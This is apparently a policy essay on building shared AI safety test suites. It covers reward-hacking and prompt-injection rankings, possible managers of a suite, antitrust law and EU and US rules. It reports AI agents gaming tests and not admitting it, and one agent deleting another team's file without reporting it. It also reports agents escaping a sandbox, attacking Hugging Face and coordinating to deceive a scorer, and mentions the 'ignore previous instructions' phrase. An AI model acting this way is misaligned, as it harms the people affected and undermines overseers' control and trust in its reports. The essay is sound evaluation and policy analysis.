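*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of reward hacking that uses 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeats each variant five times. In one run, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report the deletion. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least often, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 62.8%.

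A gap that large is probably not due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. If the systems cheat in some scenarios and never in others, more repetitions would narrow the interval only a little, and halving it would take about 100 scenarios.

Rankings also change between tests. OpenAI and Anthropic took the first seven places for avoiding reward hacking, but Google led on resisting *indirect prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), the chance that at least one of 15 attacks would succeed was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If the attacks were independent, Nemotron's figure would mean about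 a 17% chance per attack. The tracker's headline figures for chemical and biological safeguards give the chance of failure in a single attempt, so they aren't directly comparable with the 15-attack figures.

Gray Swan publishes its results under a licence that lets anyone reuse the data, so outsiders can recheck its arithmetic. But they cannot rerun the tests or check whether its researchers classified each run fairly. Another laboratory might classify the deleted file as a careless mistake, which would lower the score even though the agent had done the same thing.

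The UK AI Security Institute had measured cheating in July. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five systems the institute tested cheated on hacking tasks, and that most did not admit it when asked. This is consistent with Gray Swan's results, in which even GPT-6.2 Astra cheated occasionally. But the two used different tasks, so we can't use either set of results to verify the other.

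| Project | Who supplied the tests | Could outsiders rerun them? | Did two parties run the same test on the same system? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | Each company used its own | No | No |
| Network exercises, 2024–25 | The institutes agreed on them | Partly, where the tests and weights were public | The 2024 pilot came closest |
| Gray Swan, 2026 | Gray Swan | No, though the results are public | No |

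### Who could run a permanent suite

A permanent suite needs someone to admit and retire tests, settle disputes and pay the bills. The table compares four possible managers. The entries for the consortium draw on an existing example, MLCommons's AILuminate, while the others are inferences from each body's structure.

| Manager | Who would admit and retire tests | Who would settle disputes | Who would pay |
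| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier Model Forum | The member companies | The same companies | The same companies |
| A standards consortium | Committees of companies, academics and others | The consortium, under published rules | Members and sponsors |
| Government institutes | Officials, by agreement between countries | The institutes, or courts if a law required the tests | Taxpayers |
| An independent rating body | Its own technical staff | A separate appeals panel | Companies, governments and donors |

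Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its members know their systems well and have already agreed to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. They could start quickly and exchange dangerous test questions in private. But they would vote on tests their own products might fail, and a developer outside the group, such as China's Moonshot, would have no vote.

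A consortium brings in people who don't sell AI systems. NeuroML's elected board and independent committee govern a shared language in a similar way. An AI consortium would need stricter rules about who may vote on what, because a change to a safety test could lower a company's ranking and hurt its sales. No company loses sales when NeuroML rejects a proposed type of ion channel.

Government institutes can handle classified questions about weapons, and a network of them can have two members test the same system separately. This makes them the most natural choice to run comparisons between testing laboratories. However, they may also choose secrecy. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI but did not release it publicly.

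The idea of an independent rating body comes from a 2026 forum post that cites Euro NCAP as a precedent. Euro NCAP has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997, with backing from European governments, motoring clubs and consumer groups. Carmakers first complained that the tests were too severe for any car to earn the top rating, but a Volvo earned it five months later. Participation is voluntary, but good ratings sell cars. Euro NCAP has repeatedly tightened its tests, and it marks ratings from different periods as not comparable.

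Under the proposal, an AI company would give the body access to a new system at least a week before release and choose which evaluations it wanted. The body would run them with a standard set-up, and also with the company's preferred set-up if requested, and publish all the scores at launch. Companies, governments and donors would share the cost. The body would not depend on any single funder, and AI companies would have no seats on its board. Companies could also submit their private tests for the body to run on everyone's systems without revealing the questions. Until such a body exists, the companies could agree on shared methods for public tests and sign a joint report.

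The financial rules are sensible, but letting companies choose the tests is a mistake, because each could leave out the ones it expects to fail. Euro NCAP does not let a carmaker skip the side impact test. A week is also a short time to test agents, and the body would need some proof that the company released the same system it had submitted. This is easier for Euro NCAP because it can test a production car, and the manufacturer cannot revoke access to a car it has sold.

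Independence is hard to guarantee even with good funding rules. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about the science of outside testing and the testers' independence. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of testing organisations, has written a standard called AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs at AI companies, past consulting and pending job offers. Bak-Coleman also objects that donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that a tester may soften a report in the hope of getting access again.

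Better drafting could close most of these gaps. OpenAI, for example, lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the protocols for its embedded assessors. The worry about future access is harder to fix because it will remain as long as the company decides whom to invite. A law or a long contract that guaranteed access would help more than further disclosure.

Gray Swan has a milder version of the problem. It pays for its public tests itself and keeps editorial control, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It is developing 12 new tests with Nvidia, whose Nemotron did worst on prompt injection. That score suggests the partnership did not lead Gray Swan to favour Nvidia, although one case is not enough to prove it.

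The manager must also be able to contain the systems it tests. Faisal writes that OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a hacking evaluation, escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A small nonprofit could safely run refusal tests but might have to leave hacking evaluations like this one to a better-equipped institute.

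### What developers gain and risk

Simulator developers gained users when they supported PyNN, because researchers could reuse circuits they had already written. When simulators produced matching results, all their developers looked good. SpiNNaker did badly on speed and energy in its first comparison with NEST, but its engineers could treat that as a problem to solve. In a safety ranking, though, some company always comes last and may lose customers.

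A developer with a good score can advertise it. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, told TechCrunch that he hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top" in safety. Economic theory gives some support for this hope. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed why sellers may voluntarily reveal the quality of their products if doing so is free and buyers can trust the information.

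Suppose five developers have safety scores of 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10, and buyers assume that any developer that doesn't publish its score has the average score of those that don't. If nobody publishes, buyers expect 50 from everyone. The developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing, which lowers the average of the rest to 30. Now the developer with 50 gains by publishing, and the average falls to 20. The developer with 30 then gains by publishing too. Only the developer with 10 has not published, so buyers correctly expect 10 from it.

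This reasoning fails if buyers ignore safety scores, or if each company can publish only the result that makes it look best. OpenAI could advertise its result for reward hacking and Google its result for prompt injection, and neither would appear to be hiding anything. A shared suite will put more pressure on companies if they have to publish all the results or none.

Tests of dangerous abilities can give developers conflicting incentives. A high score on a hacking test may attract customers who want to find flaws in their own software, but the developer may also have to add safeguards or delay a release. The same company could therefore want a high score in its advertising and a low one in its safety report. A common test with one published result would make it harder to have both.

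Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is reasonable for a working jailbreak, which others could copy. But if a company repairs its system after seeing the test questions, its new score can't be compared fairly with its rivals' scores. The tester could wait for the repair, publish the original score without the dangerous details, and then test the repaired system on new questions.

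### Competition law

When rivals agree on a test, they may also be deciding which products can succeed. American courts have dealt with this problem in other industries. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer alleged that the American Gas Association had refused to approve its burner after tests that were not objective, and that gas companies then refused to supply fuel for it. The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead.

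In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote a safety code and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipes. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel makers could be liable under competition law even though they had followed the association's rules.

AI companies could face the same accusation if they admitted only tests that suited their own systems, or set requirements that a small competitor could not afford to meet. Agreeing to publish comparable scores is much safer than agreeing not to release any system below a certain score, because the second agreement directly limits what customers can buy. The risk is lower still if an independent body chooses the tests, any developer can take part, and each company decides alone how to respond to its results.

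A US law of 2004 gives standards organisations some protection from antitrust claims. If they notify the authorities of their work, they face only actual damages instead of the usual triple damages, and a court must weigh the standard's benefits against its harm to competition. The protection does not extend to the companies that take part, which is a practical reason for the Frontier Model Forum to leave the final choice of tests to someone else.

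### What the EU code and the US bills ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that an appendix to the code's safety chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A result is internally valid if it is sound under the test's own conditions, and externally valid if it also holds outside them.

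The code defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. That is closer to what the systems biologists call repeatability, and a company could meet it without anyone writing a second version of the test. The code also asks for independent outside evaluators in many cases, but it does not prescribe a common suite, so two companies can both comply and still publish scores that nobody can compare.

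In the United States, three proposals were before Congress or in draft at the start of December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the policy publication Transformer, explains that each would set up evaluations and a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous AI systems. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers of advanced systems to get approval before release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.

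Any of these would change the incentives, because a company could no longer avoid a bad score by not taking part. They would also raise the standard of proof, because a developer whose product the government had blocked would probably challenge the result. Its lawyers would ask how much the score varies between runs and whether a second laboratory had found the same thing. A regulator would need good answers to both before making its first decision.

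### The case against one common suite

A single suite may encourage developers to fix only what it measures, as happened in crash testing. In 2012, the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety began testing how well cars protect the driver when only the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle, and manufacturers strengthened their cars. In 2016, the institute crashed seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings on the passenger's side. Only one would have earned a good rating. The institute then introduced a passenger-side rating.

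AI developers could do the same with a fixed list of hazards. The format of the tests can narrow attention further. The international network's guide warns that automatic scoring favours abilities that a machine can easily mark. A suite might therefore have hundreds of questions with definite answers but very few tests of whether an AI gradually encourages a user's delusions over a month of conversation.

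Developers that rely on the same tests also share the same blind spots. Suppose a common suite has a 70% chance of catching a particular dangerous behaviour. Three companies instead write weaker tests, each with a 50% chance, and run them on one another's systems. If the tests fail independently, at least one will catch the behaviour 87.5% of the time. The OpenAI–Anthropic exercise supports using varied tests, since OpenAI valued Anthropic's partly because they covered unfamiliar subjects such as whistleblowing. If both companies had used one agreed suite, OpenAI would have had more comparable results but fewer unexpected findings.

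A common suite need not replace other tests. Companies could run a small shared core for comparison and continue to write their own tests and try them on each other's systems. But buyers and officials might look only at the shared score, and companies might then cut the testing that no longer affects their ranking. A regulator or large customer could counter this by asking developers which other tests they ran and what the results were. Independent implementations of the shared tests would catch some coding errors, but not a hazard that everyone had overlooked.

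The objection that tests become outdated quickly is well founded. Three of the systems in OpenAI's 2025 report had perfect scores on the password test, so it could not rank them. Attackers also improve. Kolter recalls that an attacker could once just tell an AI to ignore its previous instructions, but successful attacks now use long passages of text and code that look like legitimate context. Gray Swan's prompt-injection test is already on version 2.0. A test that took a committee two years to approve would often no longer distinguish between systems.

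A safety test, though, can still be useful once it is too easy to rank systems. If every current system keeps its password secret but next year's version of one reveals it, the developer needs to know. The managers could move easy tests to a set that every new system must pass, much as programmers keep old unit tests, and use newer tests for comparisons. They could also decide in advance when to move a test, for example once the five best systems all score above 95%, so that no company can lobby to keep a test on which it is ahead.
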